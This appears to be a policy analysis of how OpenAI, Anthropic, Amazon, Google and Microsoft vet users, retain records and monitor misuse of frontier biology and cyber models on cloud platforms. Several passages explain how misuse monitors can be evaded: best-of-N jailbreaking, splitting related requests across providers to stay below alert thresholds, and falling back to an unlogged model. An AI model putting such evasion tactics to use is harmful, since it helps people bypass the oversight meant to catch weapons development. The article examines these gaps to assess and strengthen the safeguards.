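| Models | OpenAI's mainline models | Rosalind 5.5 with Discovery-specific safeguards | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research; GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set of organisations |
| Monitoring | OpenAI may demand documents at any time | Stricter than for Research | Lighter than for Discovery |
| Use through OpenAI's API | Not specified on the form | With separate approval | With separate approval |
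| Use through Amazon Bedrock, late November 2026 | No cloud named on the form | Not available | Not available |

OpenAI monitors the tier for less sensitive work more strictly, probably because it vets Research applicants more closely before granting access and so sees less need to monitor them afterwards.

Suppose a Danish drug company wants one of its virologists to use GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An employee with authority to represent the company applies, and OpenAI decides which tier the company qualifies for. An owner or administrator must then accept the terms and prices and activate access for the right organisation. Before the virologist can use the model, the company must also add her to the approved workspace, its shared area in ChatGPT, and give her a role with Rosalind switched on. During an initial two-week preview for administrators, the new model stays off unless one of them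 turns it on.

A mistake at any step can weaken security. ChatGPT adds up the permissions from all of a user's roles, so switching Rosalind off in one role doesn't block a user who has another role that allows it. At universities, approval for one laboratory doesn't extend to everyone with the same email domain. The Rosalind Academic Plan offers American academic laboratories free seats, but without API access. The virologist in Taiwan couldn't use that plan, although the university could apply as an institution.

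Approval for ChatGPT doesn't cover the API, which customers use to call the model from their own software. In ChatGPT, OpenAI approves a workspace whose members sign in as themselves. API organisations have their own members and keys, and OpenAI approves each one separately. OpenAI doesn't explain the policy, but a program with an API key can answer questions from anybody, and OpenAI can't determine who would use that program from the named scientists in a workspace.

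The same concern probably explains why customers can't put Rosalind into products for outside users. OpenAI limits approval to internal work by authorised staff and forbids customers from passing on access through a product, API, agent or service. Under these terms, Benchling, the research software company whose assistants run on Claude, couldn't offer Rosalind to its customers. OpenAI would see every request Benchling sent to the model, but it wouldn't have checked the people who wrote them. The rule also seems to restrict the developers in Rosalind Biodefense. They could use the model to build a public tool, but a tool that forwarded its users' questions to Rosalind would need a special arrangement. OpenAI says the ban on customer-facing products applies "at this time".

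### Bedrock, Azure and the mainline approval

On the help page, last updated around 1 November, OpenAI gives no reason for leaving Rosalind off Bedrock. Its other statements about restricting the model are more general. At the launch, its life sciences product lead, Yunyun Wang, said the aim was to maximise use while limiting misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. A spokesperson told TIME that trusted access lets OpenAI release more capable systems to vetted users sooner, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хора?*. These statements explain why OpenAI limits access to approved customers, but not why those customers can't use Rosalind through Bedrock.

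OpenAI is less clear about Azure. It lists ChatGPT, Codex (its coding agent) and its own API as the places where approved institutions can use Rosalind, and doesn't mention Azure. Rosalind probably isn't sold there either, but OpenAI doesn't rule it out as it does for Bedrock.

Microsoft does sell the mainline models, under its own access rules. On 3 September, Microsoft said in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model was reaching Foundry through Microsoft's Limited Access Program. By 14 September it had changed the announcement to describe Astra as generally available. Customers who want looser content filters or less abuse monitoring on models sold by Azure apply to Microsoft, which accepts only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme. A looser filter wouldn't necessarily change what the model itself refuses.

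A laboratory with mainline biology approval therefore can't count on that approval applying on either cloud. The addendum is part of the customer's agreement with OpenAI, and the form asks for an OpenAI organisation ID (or "N/A" if the applicant has none). According to OpenAI's developer guide, Amazon's commercial terms apply on Bedrock, and AWS manages access to the models. An approval recorded for an OpenAI organisation won't carry over to an AWS account unless someone links the two. OpenAI and Amazon may do this privately for large customers, but the form has no option for it.

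### Is the exclusion about monitoring or timing?

Rosalind's safeguards support the idea that OpenAI keeps the model off Bedrock to protect its vetting and monitoring. With GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI gave up real-time blocking and relied on vetting customers and reviewing their use. In the June system card, it says it looks for activity that doesn't fit the approved purpose and for changes in a customer's users or "deployment pathway". It also says the review depends on how the customer runs the model and what information OpenAI has.

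If OpenAI supplied GPT-Rosalind, its most permissive biology model, through Bedrock, it would see very little of how customers use the model, and less than on any other service. As of 29 November 2026, OpenAI states that AWS shares no requests or answers with it when data retention is at the default setting or switched off.

OpenAI already accepts the same lack of visibility into customer content with Astra, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. This weakens the explanation, though the comparison isn't exact because Astra refuses far more biology questions than Rosalind. OpenAI and Amazon could also agree on different data rules for Rosalind. OpenAI's promise about the two retention settings suggests that AWS may share content under some other setting, which Rosalind customers could be required to use. On OpenAI's own platform, Rosalind approval doesn't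 "by itself" switch on zero data retention, which implies that some approved customers may get it separately. If they do, OpenAI is willing to provide Rosalind without keeping full records in at least some cases.

The need to vet customers is by itself a poor reason for the exclusion. OpenAI could vet a drug company that uses Bedrock as it vets any other, and tie the approval to the company's AWS account. The company's administrator would then decide which scientists get the model, much as a workspace owner does in ChatGPT.

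The other explanation is that Rosalind is a new product and OpenAI has only recently begun selling through Bedrock. When Rosalind launched in April, OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft still limited sales through other clouds. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) dates the general availability of those two products to June, a month after OpenAI revised the arrangement. Rosalind was in preview until September. The word "currently" on the help page also suggests that the reason is timing more than principle.

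Bedrock would be awkward for Rosalind in other ways too. OpenAI designed the model to work with scientific databases and software, but in November the Bedrock versions of OpenAI's models lacked remote connections to outside tools, hosted file search and a built-in shell for running commands. Developers can write their own tool connections, however, and OpenAI supports using Codex with Bedrock, so a reduced version of Rosalind on Bedrock looks feasible.

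OpenAI may also prefer to sell Rosalind directly. It has a dedicated life sciences team and uses McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain to help customers fit the model into their work. There is no evidence that this is why Rosalind isn't on Bedrock, and at least one of its launch customers, Amgen, welcomed OpenAI's mainline models on AWS as "an important new path", IT Brief UK reported.

Timing explains well why Rosalind was missing from Bedrock in the spring and summer. It explains the absence in November less well, because Amazon was already running Astra, and GPT-Rosalind-6 is the same model with a looser limit. Adding that limit and a list of approved accounts would take real work, but far less than hosting a new model. So OpenAI's wish to keep monitoring Rosalind's users is probably at least part of the reason. The terms on which Rosalind reaches Bedrock, if it does, would be better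 evidence. If Amazon has to send requests to OpenAI for review, monitoring was the obstacle, but if Rosalind arrives under the default settings, with OpenAI seeing nothing, the delay was probably commercial or technical.

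## Who keeps and reads the records of Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock on launch day. At first, customers had to let Amazon share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic. By September 2026, Amazon had stopped sharing them, and it now stores and reviews them itself. OpenAI has kept its Rosalind model off Bedrock, where OpenAI would see very little of how customers use the model.

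### What Amazon promised before Fable 5

Until June 2026, a Bedrock customer could expect that no person would read its prompts. On 3 June, AWS still described its abuse detection as fully automated. It said that classifiers scored requests and answers for harmful content, no employee looked at the text, and Bedrock neither stored it nor sent it to model developers. Anthropic had likewise stated in its older Bedrock terms that the technology it supplied to AWS gave it no access to customers' prompts or outputs.

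The AWS service terms of 1 June let Amazon store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives changes to companies' terms. Fable 5 came out eight days later, so Amazon was probably preparing for its release.

### The June rule and `provider_data_share`

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and designated both as Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models that are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. The main consequence is that whoever runs the service must keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then delete them, unless a safety investigation or the law requires longer storage.

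The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which had to give that up wherever they wanted to use Fable. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a customer on Anthropic's own platform could turn retention on for one workspace without changing the others. On Microsoft Foundry, a customer with zero retention had to create a separate Azure subscription. The rule changed nothing for ordinary users of Anthropic's apps, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

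On Bedrock, the customer had to choose a setting called `provider_data_share`, which let Amazon keep the customer's requests and the model's answers and share them with the model's developer. In its launch post, AWS told customers that Anthropic required human review and 30 days of retention, and that once they opted in, their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Amazon changed its service terms the same day. According to ConductAtlas, a customer who consented was instructing AWS to transfer its content and associated metadata to Anthropic, which would process them under its own data agreement.

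The setting permitted data sharing, and each model had its own list of accepted settings. In mid-June, AWS's *Data retention* listed only `provider_data_share` for Fable 5, but for Claude Opus 4.8 it also listed a setting that kept data within AWS. A company could therefore allow sharing across its whole account without sending its Opus traffic to Anthropic. It could also allow sharing in only one project. A hospital, for example, might have used Fable in a software development project and kept patient records in another project, where Amazon would refuse any call to Fable.

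AWS said the records would leave its boundary, while Anthropic said that for Bedrock customers "retained data stays in AWS". The security firm Securosis suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers accessed the records inside Amazon's storage. The location made little difference to customers worried about who could read their prompts, since Anthropic could read them in either case.

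This arrangement seems to have lasted through the summer, apart from an interruption in June when a US export directive took both models off sale. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* describes a user who tried the model in early July and got an error until he chose `provider_data_share`. He had already chosen it in June for one of Bedrock's two interfaces, but the other had its own setting.

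### Anthropic's case for pooling the records

Anthropic's argument starts from misuse that nobody can recognise in a single exchange. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. One failed attempt could be an accident, but hundreds together are hard to mistake for one. Anthropic also cites state espionage and data extortion. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which Anthropic published on 1 September, adds stolen credentials. A thief with a bank employee's password looks like the employee until someone compares the new requests with the old ones.

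Keeping records makes it possible to compare requests over time. Anthropic also wants to compare requests across accounts, which requires one monitor that can read the records of all the accounts involved.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm after ten related requests in 30 days, even if each looks innocent by itself. Someone with a dangerous project sends six through an Anthropic account and six through Bedrock. If Anthropic can read both sets, its monitor counts twelve and raises the alarm. If each company holds only the six sent through its own service, neither monitor reaches ten and nobody investigates. These numbers are invented.

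Each company could lower its threshold to six related questions, but honest customers ask related questions too. If 1,000 honest customers a month reached ten and 20,000 reached six, reviewers would get twenty times as many false alarms at the lower threshold.

The companies could instead exchange only counts, with Amazon reporting six requests in some category and Anthropic adding its own six. But they would have to know that the two accounts belonged to the same person, and someone hiding a project would probably register them under different names. A monitor that could read all twelve requests might still detect that they described the same experiment. This is a good reason to pool the text, though Anthropic doesn't say in its published policy how its software would combine records from different platforms.

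Dividing records between companies matters much less when an attacker sends many requests. Someone who splits 600 variations of a prompt evenly between two companies still sends 300 to each, far above any sensible monitoring threshold. Divided records benefit patient people who need only a few good answers. With accounts at three companies that keep separate records, such a person could send nine requests to each, 27 in all, without setting off a monitor.

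### Why customers objected

Many customers had chosen Bedrock because the model's developer couldn't see their data. Securosis wrote that "Bedrock's neutrality was the product" and that without it Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, the old guarantee had got Bedrock through procurement and legal review.

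The change made Anthropic a sub-processor, a further company that handles data on a customer's behalf. Customers subject to European privacy law would have to amend contracts, update their published lists of processors and reconsider their legal basis for each use. American health organisations had a more basic problem. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had a HIPAA-required contract with AWS but not with Anthropic, and so couldn't legally share patient data with Anthropic. A German practitioner called the new rule a deal breaker.

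Chris Farris, who wrote the Securosis critique, also worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. This objection is weaker than the others because Amazon is also American. A European customer already faces this risk through Amazon, and sharing its records with Anthropic would increase the risk by exposing a second company to such demands.

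Some of the anger was about the launch itself. Amazon released the setting with the model and gave security teams no warning. Anyone with the right key could turn on sharing for a whole account with one command. AWS provided a rule that let an organisation forbid this, but Farris says it wasn't in the documentation when the announcement went out. The command could also go through a newer Bedrock interface that logged its events separately, so a company's existing alarms might miss it. Amazon could have fixed these problems without changing who read the records.

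In a report quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the policy, and that it could hurt the business if competitors didn't follow. Competitors did not follow. In August OpenAI announced its own zero-retention offer, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

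### The switch to `aws_review`

ConductAtlas shows that the 20 August version of Amazon's service terms still had the transfer clause. Amazon removed it in the next version, on 1 September. A week later, AWS (2026) announced a new setting for Fable 5.1, `aws_review`, under which Amazon keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its own staff do the human review. AWS confirmed in its launch post for the model that customers didn't have to share anything with the developer. The setting now also covers Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

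The table gives the settings as of 23 November 2026, according to the latest version of AWS's *Data retention*. A fifth option, `inherit`, means a project uses its account's setting, or the model's default if the account has none.

| Setting | What Amazon keeps | Who may review it | Does Fable work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `none` | Nothing | Nobody | Only for customers with an exemption |
| `default` | Whatever the model's own policy requires | Automated systems | No |
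| `aws_review` | All Fable traffic, for up to 30 days | Amazon | Yes |
| `provider_data_share` (legacy) | The same as under `aws_review` | Amazon | Yes |

A customer that chose `provider_data_share` in June can leave it in place. Amazon says it doesn't share content with developers "today" under any setting, so the old permission has no effect. But the permission still stands, so a company that doesn't want Anthropic to read its prompts has good reason to withdraw it. Amazon recommends changing to `aws_review` because that setting describes what actually happens.

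This also settles whether Amazon might share OpenAI customers' content under some other Bedrock setting. As of late November, no setting led to sharing.

Neither company has explained the switch. The most likely reason is customer pressure, because Anthropic announced its own response to the complaints on the same day that Amazon changed its terms. Customers no longer have to accept Anthropic as another company handling their data, which removes the main legal difficulty. However, an Amazon employee may now read a customer's text, so the new arrangement doesn't restore the old promise. Amazon's retention page allows for review of any Fable request, while its abuse-detection page limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. A law firm with privileged documents would want Amazon to confirm which applies.

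The switch to `aws_review` helps the person who split twelve requests between Bedrock and Anthropic, because Anthropic can no longer compare the two sets of six. Under the June terms, it could have received the six sent through Bedrock.

### Zero retention until the end of 2026

Anthropic lets organisations eligible for its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) use the three Fable models with zero data retention until they can move to the new system. This exemption covers a company's own internal applications. Providers of some products built on Claude may also extend it to their business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic.

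On Bedrock, a customer approved for an exemption can set data retention to `none` and still call Fable. In October, AWS's *Data retention* said that Anthropic managed eligibility for the exemption. By late November, Amazon was directing customers to their AWS account team or AWS Support. Real-time classifiers still check every exempt customer's requests, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

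The exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasons for keeping records. Anthropic cites stolen enterprise credentials as one danger, but a thief who gets into an exempt bank's account will leave no stored prompts to review. Anthropic may have judged that large companies with their own security teams were a tolerable risk for a few months, and that it would otherwise lose them as customers. That is a reasonable commercial decision, but it leaves a temporary gap in the monitoring Anthropic called necessary in June.

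### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work

Under EFS, prompts and answers are still kept for 30 days, but the customer can store them in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Software searches them for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or traffic that suggests a stolen password. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most capable models, told Metz that the cloud service will run Anthropic's software in occasional 15-minute scans. If the software finds something, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversation and decides what to do. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't open the conversation.

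Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest American banks. Many said any human reviewer had to be their own employee, because rules govern who may see legal advice, confidential financial information or drug-safety reports. Munish Kumar Sharma, identified in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* as Wells Fargo's head of information security, said the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic "operates the detection". Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud providers to store and move the data, a cost that Turow called immaterial.

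Anthropic planned to begin rolling out an early version of EFS on 23 November 2026. It intends to support Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry as well as its own services, in phases. In early November AWS still described customer-controlled storage and keys on Bedrock as plans, but it gave a firm end date for the exemption of 31 December 2026. After that, Amazon will keep all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. A Bedrock customer that relies on zero retention and can't use EFS by then will have to accept Amazon's storage or stop using Fable.

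Like the logs that Anthropic advises cloud customers to keep, EFS offers little protection when the customer itself is misusing the model. Anthropic's alert helps somewhat, because Anthropic then knows that something is wrong, though it can't see what. Anthropic could ask questions or, if the customer uses Bedrock, ask Amazon to suspend the account.

It's less clear how EFS would handle the twelve requests. Anthropic says the system allows monitoring "across time and accounts", which is easy to picture when all the accounts belong to one company, but harder when each company's records sit in a separate store under separate keys. The scanning software would have to send Anthropic a weak signal after six requests, before there was enough for a proper alert, and Anthropic would have to match it with signals from elsewhere, but it hasn't described any such process.

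Even so, Anthropic may learn more about misuse on Bedrock from a customer that chooses EFS for privacy, such as a bank, than from one that accepts Amazon's standard terms. Turow said that Anthropic will get an alert when a scan finds a problem, and Anthropic says the controls are designed to work the same way through its cloud partners. Amazon makes no similar commitment in its documentation for `aws_review`.

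### Do the policies follow the model?

Anthropic says its policies for Covered Models "follow the model," and AWS (2026) likewise says they apply wherever a company offers the models. This is mostly true of record keeping. When Fable 5 became available in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that offers models from several developers, GitHub (2026) told users that the model required data retention, unlike the other Claude models there. Amazon made a similar change to its terms for Kiro, its own coding tool.

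Anthropic requires records to be kept for at least 30 days, and Amazon promises to keep them for at most 30, so Amazon can meet both terms only by keeping every record for exactly 30 days. It probably does, but a customer who reads only the AWS page wouldn't know about the minimum.

The person reading the records doesn't follow the model at all. The table compares the arrangements for Fable, leaving aside customers with zero retention.

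| Where the customer uses Fable | Who holds the records | Who reviews flagged text | What Anthropic receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API or Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | Prompts and answers |
| Bedrock, June 2026 | Disputed between AWS and Anthropic | Apparently Anthropic | Prompts, answers and metadata |
| Bedrock, November 2026 | Amazon | Amazon | No prompts or answers |
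| Google Cloud | They stay in Google's cloud | Not specified by Anthropic | Not specified by Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Flagged text stays in Azure storage | Anthropic | Access to flagged text, plus classifier scores and identifiers |
| Any supported platform with EFS storage | The customer | The customer | An alert without the conversation |

Of the three clouds, Microsoft Foundry comes closest to what Anthropic asked for in June. Anthropic's reviewers could in principle connect six flagged requests on Foundry with six on Anthropic's own platform. For Google Cloud, Anthropic says only that customers must enable retention and that the data stays in Google Cloud. Google manages the service there, which suggests that it also does the reviewing. If so, Google would hold a separate set of records, as Amazon does.

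Anthropic may still learn something about Bedrock customers without seeing their text. One version of the AWS service terms archived by ConductAtlas lets Amazon tell a developer how customers use that developer's model, as long as the information includes no customer content. Amazon may also tell Anthropic when a request carries certain labels from products such as Claude Code. Anthropic could use this information to spot an unusual rise in traffic, but probably not to recognise a dangerous project.

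AWS says that it stores and processes the Bedrock records itself, but not who wrote the software that scans them. Under EFS, the cloud provider runs Anthropic's detection software. If Amazon uses the same software for `aws_review`, it benefits from Anthropic's knowledge of how people misuse its models, even though the records don't go back to Anthropic. Amazon's monitor would then be as good as Anthropic's at assessing its own six requests, but it still wouldn't count the other six.

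### OpenAI's models, and the gap after a fallback

Amazon stores all traffic from Fable. For OpenAI's models, except a few whose weights anyone can download, it stores only traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, so that it can run automated checks. Eligible customers can request zero retention for these OpenAI models.

Suppose someone sends six related requests to a model on Bedrock and the classifier flags two. With an OpenAI model, Amazon keeps only those two. With Fable, it keeps all six and can review the other four if it later learns what to look for. Storing only flagged requests protects honest customers' privacy much better, because Amazon never keeps most of their work. But it depends on the classifier flagging each step as it happens, so a project made up of harmless-looking steps would leave almost no record.

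GPT-6 Astra falls under the lighter rule despite its Critical rating for cybersecurity. So what Amazon keeps seems to depend more on what each developer has negotiated than on how dangerous the model is. Bedrock's design allows Amazon to store all of Astra's traffic, as it already does for Fable.

Fable's own records are also incomplete. When the classifier blocks a Fable request on Bedrock, the customer's software can send the question to Opus 4.8 instead. AWS said in June that Opus's rules then apply, so Amazon doesn't keep the answer. According to AWS's November documentation, Amazon still keeps nothing from Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. A reviewer at Amazon could see that someone had asked Fable a question that was blocked, but not Opus's answer or any later questions they asked it.

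## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and its extension to cloud customers

Security professionals have had more success than biologists in using special approvals on cloud platforms. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) relaxes Claude's cybersecurity filters for people who defend computer systems, or who look for weaknesses by attacking them with the owner's permission. In July 2026 the programme excluded customers of Bedrock and of Google's managed Claude service. By October Anthropic had opened it to customers of all three large clouds, with an extra condition for Bedrock.

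### From July to December 2026

CVP began with Opus and Sonnet, the models Anthropic sells to everyone. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, as it stood on 17 July 2026, explains that filters on these models block work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, even after CVP approval. Approval does lift blocks on work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a vulnerability to prove that it is real.

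According to the July page, Foundry customers were to apply with their Azure account details, and the programme was not available on Bedrock or on Vertex AI, where Google runs Claude. Anthropic runs Claude on Foundry, so it could adjust the filter and read the records there without another company's help.

Amazon could already restrict a whole model to chosen customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced in April that organisations on an initial allow-list could use that model through Bedrock. CVP also needed a lighter filter for selected users of Opus and Sonnet. The security vendor NopSec says in an undated post that it joined CVP through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. If it joined before October, its approval probably took effect only on Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs.

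On 6 October Anthropic merged CVP with Project Glasswing, which had given organisations securing critical software access to Mythos. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The merged programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

The new help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, is marked as updated on 6 October 2026. But by 2 December it named Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, so Anthropic must have edited it later without changing the date. The version online on 24 October still advertised a 14 October webinar as upcoming, so its text probably dates from the first week of the expansion. Both versions list all three clouds, with restrictions on Bedrock.

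| How the customer uses Claude | CVP on 17 July 2026 | CVP on 2 December 2026 | Stored text that Anthropic can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and API | Available | All tiers, depending on the plan | Prompts and answers |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Not listed | All tiers | Prompts and answers |
| Microsoft Foundry | Available | All tiers | Flagged text |
| Google-managed service | Not available | All tiers, if the customer shares data with Anthropic | Prompts and answers |
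| Amazon Bedrock | Not available | All tiers, but only with a retention exemption or, later, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) | None |
| Intermediary platform | On some platforms | Defense and Red Team Access | Depends on the service underneath |

### Three tiers of access

Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing (simulated attacks) and exploit development. It is only for organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access allows up to 25 people in an organisation to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says existing Glasswing members will move to this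 tier.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 on multistage cyber operations at different access tiers. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges. Without CVP, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. A cloud provider that mistakenly gave a Defense customer the Red Team setting would therefore be providing a far more capable attack tool.

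Anthropic also considers who might benefit from the work. Its October page lists reasons for refusing an applicant, including the risk that a government could compel access or that the capabilities would pass to someone else. Anthropic takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

### How an approval reaches a cloud account

A security team that uses Claude Platform on AWS first creates a free Anthropic account. An administrator enters the team's 12-digit AWS account number in Anthropic's Verification Portal, then uses a link or command from the portal to create a verification role inside the AWS account. Creating the role proves control of the account because it requires administrative rights, whereas anyone might learn the account number. Google and Azure customers run separate commands to prove control of their projects or subscriptions.

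The administrator then applies for CVP. Anthropic checks the applicant's identity and the organisation's registration details, and the organisation attests to its security controls. Once Anthropic approves a tier, the administrator switches it on for the linked account. Access to Mythos on a cloud starts about five business days after approval. An organisation can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google projects and can add one later without reapplying.

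A biology grant on a cloud would first require matching the approved organisation with an account number. Linking does this, but it doesn't identify the right team inside that account. In October, Anthropic said a grant on Claude Platform on AWS applied to every workspace. It now advises customers to keep each grant in its own workspace, role or cloud account.

The approval also has limits that the cloud account can't represent. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email that a recipient posted in September, restricts the adjustment to the uses described in the application. Anthropic can withdraw the adjustment if the organisation does other work, but only someone who can see the requests, or who hears about them from the customer, would know about that work.

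Some protections are easier to enforce on Anthropic's own platform. A workspace in its console stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, and if an organisation exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose CVP access. Anthropic's page describes no such automatic checks for Bedrock, Foundry or Google's managed service, where people sign in with credentials from the cloud provider. For those services, Anthropic may have to rely on customers to report accurately whether they comply. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow static or long-lived API keys.

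### What Google asks for

Customers of Google's managed service must take two further steps. First, someone with authority to bind the customer must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for each project. Under the version last modified on 30 July 2026, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 30 days, and to let authorised staff read them when necessary. A company that resells the models must impose equivalent duties on many of its customers and give Google the right to enforce them directly.

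The customer must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic, separately for each model and location it uses, so Anthropic receives the text even though Google runs the model. Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring page (23 November 2026) says that Google and the model's developer both run automated tools on the logs, and that Google employees may read flagged prompts. It also says that Anthropic requires data sharing for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Google's service is therefore much closer to Foundry than to Bedrock in who sees the records.

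Google prepared for CVP before offering it. On 25 August, Google Cloud listed a setting called `advanced_ai_enabled` for Opus and Sonnet within CVP, but said it did not yet support CVP. The addendum covers those models' traffic, and its logging rules apply, only when the setting is on. Google can therefore keep extra records for approved security teams without keeping them for every Opus customer.

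The contract is also clearer than on Bedrock. Google says Anthropic's commercial terms, or another agreement with Anthropic, govern the use of Claude on its platform. The customer has obligations to both companies, regardless of which one notices a breach.

### Why Bedrock has an extra condition

Anthropic says that the Cyber Verification Program requires human review of automated safety flags by default, and that Bedrock doesn't yet support such review. That appears to contradict Amazon, which introduced `aws_review` for Fable 5.1 in September and says its own staff can review the stored records. Anthropic published its explanation about a month later and was still giving it on 2 December.

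This may be partly because the two companies are describing different models. `aws_review` applies to Fable, while CVP covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. Amazon keeps nothing from Opus 4.8, and if it treats Opus 5.5 the same way, a reviewer would have no text to review after a flag. Google's separate setting for CVP traffic avoids this problem.

Anthropic may also mean review by its own staff, or at least by someone with access to the customer's application. An Amazon reviewer who sees a request to exploit a bank's server can't tell from the text whether the bank hired the tester. Anthropic can read at least the flagged text on every cloud route except Bedrock, where it can't read any. This explanation is better because it would apply even to Mythos, whose records Amazon could easily keep as it does Fable's, but neither company has confirmed it.

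The exception for Bedrock is strange. Since October, customers with a data-retention exemption have been able to use CVP even though nobody stores their requests, but ordinary customers, whose Fable requests Amazon keeps for 30 days, have not. Anthropic seems to trust the exempt organisations enough to do without review for a while, which weakens its claim that the programme needs review. It made a similar choice in the spring, when allow-listed organisations could use Mythos Preview on Bedrock while AWS still described its abuse detection as fully automated.

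EFS should give more Bedrock customers a way into the program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the public beta, which opened on 23 November, includes Bedrock. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, people on the customer's own security team read any flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic.

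If the approved organisation is the attacker, its staff decide what to report. Honest customers also have to staff the queue of alerts, as Help Net Security pointed out when Anthropic announced EFS, and a small hospital may struggle to do that.

On 2 December, Anthropic's help page still described EFS as upcoming, so it was unclear whether a Bedrock customer in the beta could enable a CVP tier. This will matter more in January, when the retention exemption will have ended. EFS could then be the only way to use CVP on Bedrock, unless the companies agree on another form of review.

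### Coding tools and security firms

A customer can also get CVP approval for use on an intermediary platform that supports the program. The platform gives the customer a short-lived enrolment link. The customer opens it, signs in to Anthropic's portal, confirms the connection between the two accounts and applies for CVP. Anthropic can then approve that customer without relaxing the filter for all the platform's users. Anthropic offers only Defense and Red Team Access this way.

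Some platforms had this before Google or Amazon did. Cursor, an AI coding tool, let customers on its Enterprise plan apply for one group of their users, according to documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) copied on 26 June. Cursor described the result as access to eligible Claude models "without cyber safeguards". That overstates it, because Anthropic still blocks plainly malicious work. People who used their own Anthropic API key on a platform could apply directly to Anthropic.

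Different rules apply when a security firm wants to use its own approval to serve clients who have none. CVP covers internal work by default, and the firm needs a separate approval for each service or product. By 2 December 2026 Anthropic was accepting applications for two kinds:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude and give the client a finished result, such as a report or repaired code.
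- In a constrained product, clients use a tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Only defensive products qualify, and they must have data retention on. In October Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing applications for any products.

Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

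In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explained the reason for this distinction. An attacker with direct access can steer the model towards harmful work, while someone who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less with it. Client firms also don't have to pass Anthropic's checks, so a strict limit on what they can ask for replaces vetting. OpenAI is stricter with Rosalind, which customers may not build into products for outsiders.

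A security firm on Bedrock seems to have no way to do either kind of work under CVP. Anthropic lets exempt organisations use the programme without retention only for internal work, and on 2 December the exemption was the only established way to get CVP on Bedrock. The firm could move its client work to Claude Platform on AWS and still pay through AWS, but Anthropic would then process its clients' data.

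### What a biology programme could reuse

Approval for cybersecurity work does not remove Claude's biology safeguards at any tier. A drug company's security team could use Mythos 5.2 on Google Cloud to test the company's network, but the biology filter would still apply to a virologist using the same project. Anthropic describes the model as highly capable in both fields, so a cloud provider that supported both programmes would need to adjust the model's cybersecurity and biology filters independently.

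Account linking would need little change, because the Verification Portal already offers a list of programmes and a biology grant could attach to the same linked accounts. Google's logging and data-sharing rules would also work, since they already cover Mythos. So although a lack of records might justify keeping biology grants off Bedrock, it is a poor reason to keep them off Google Cloud.

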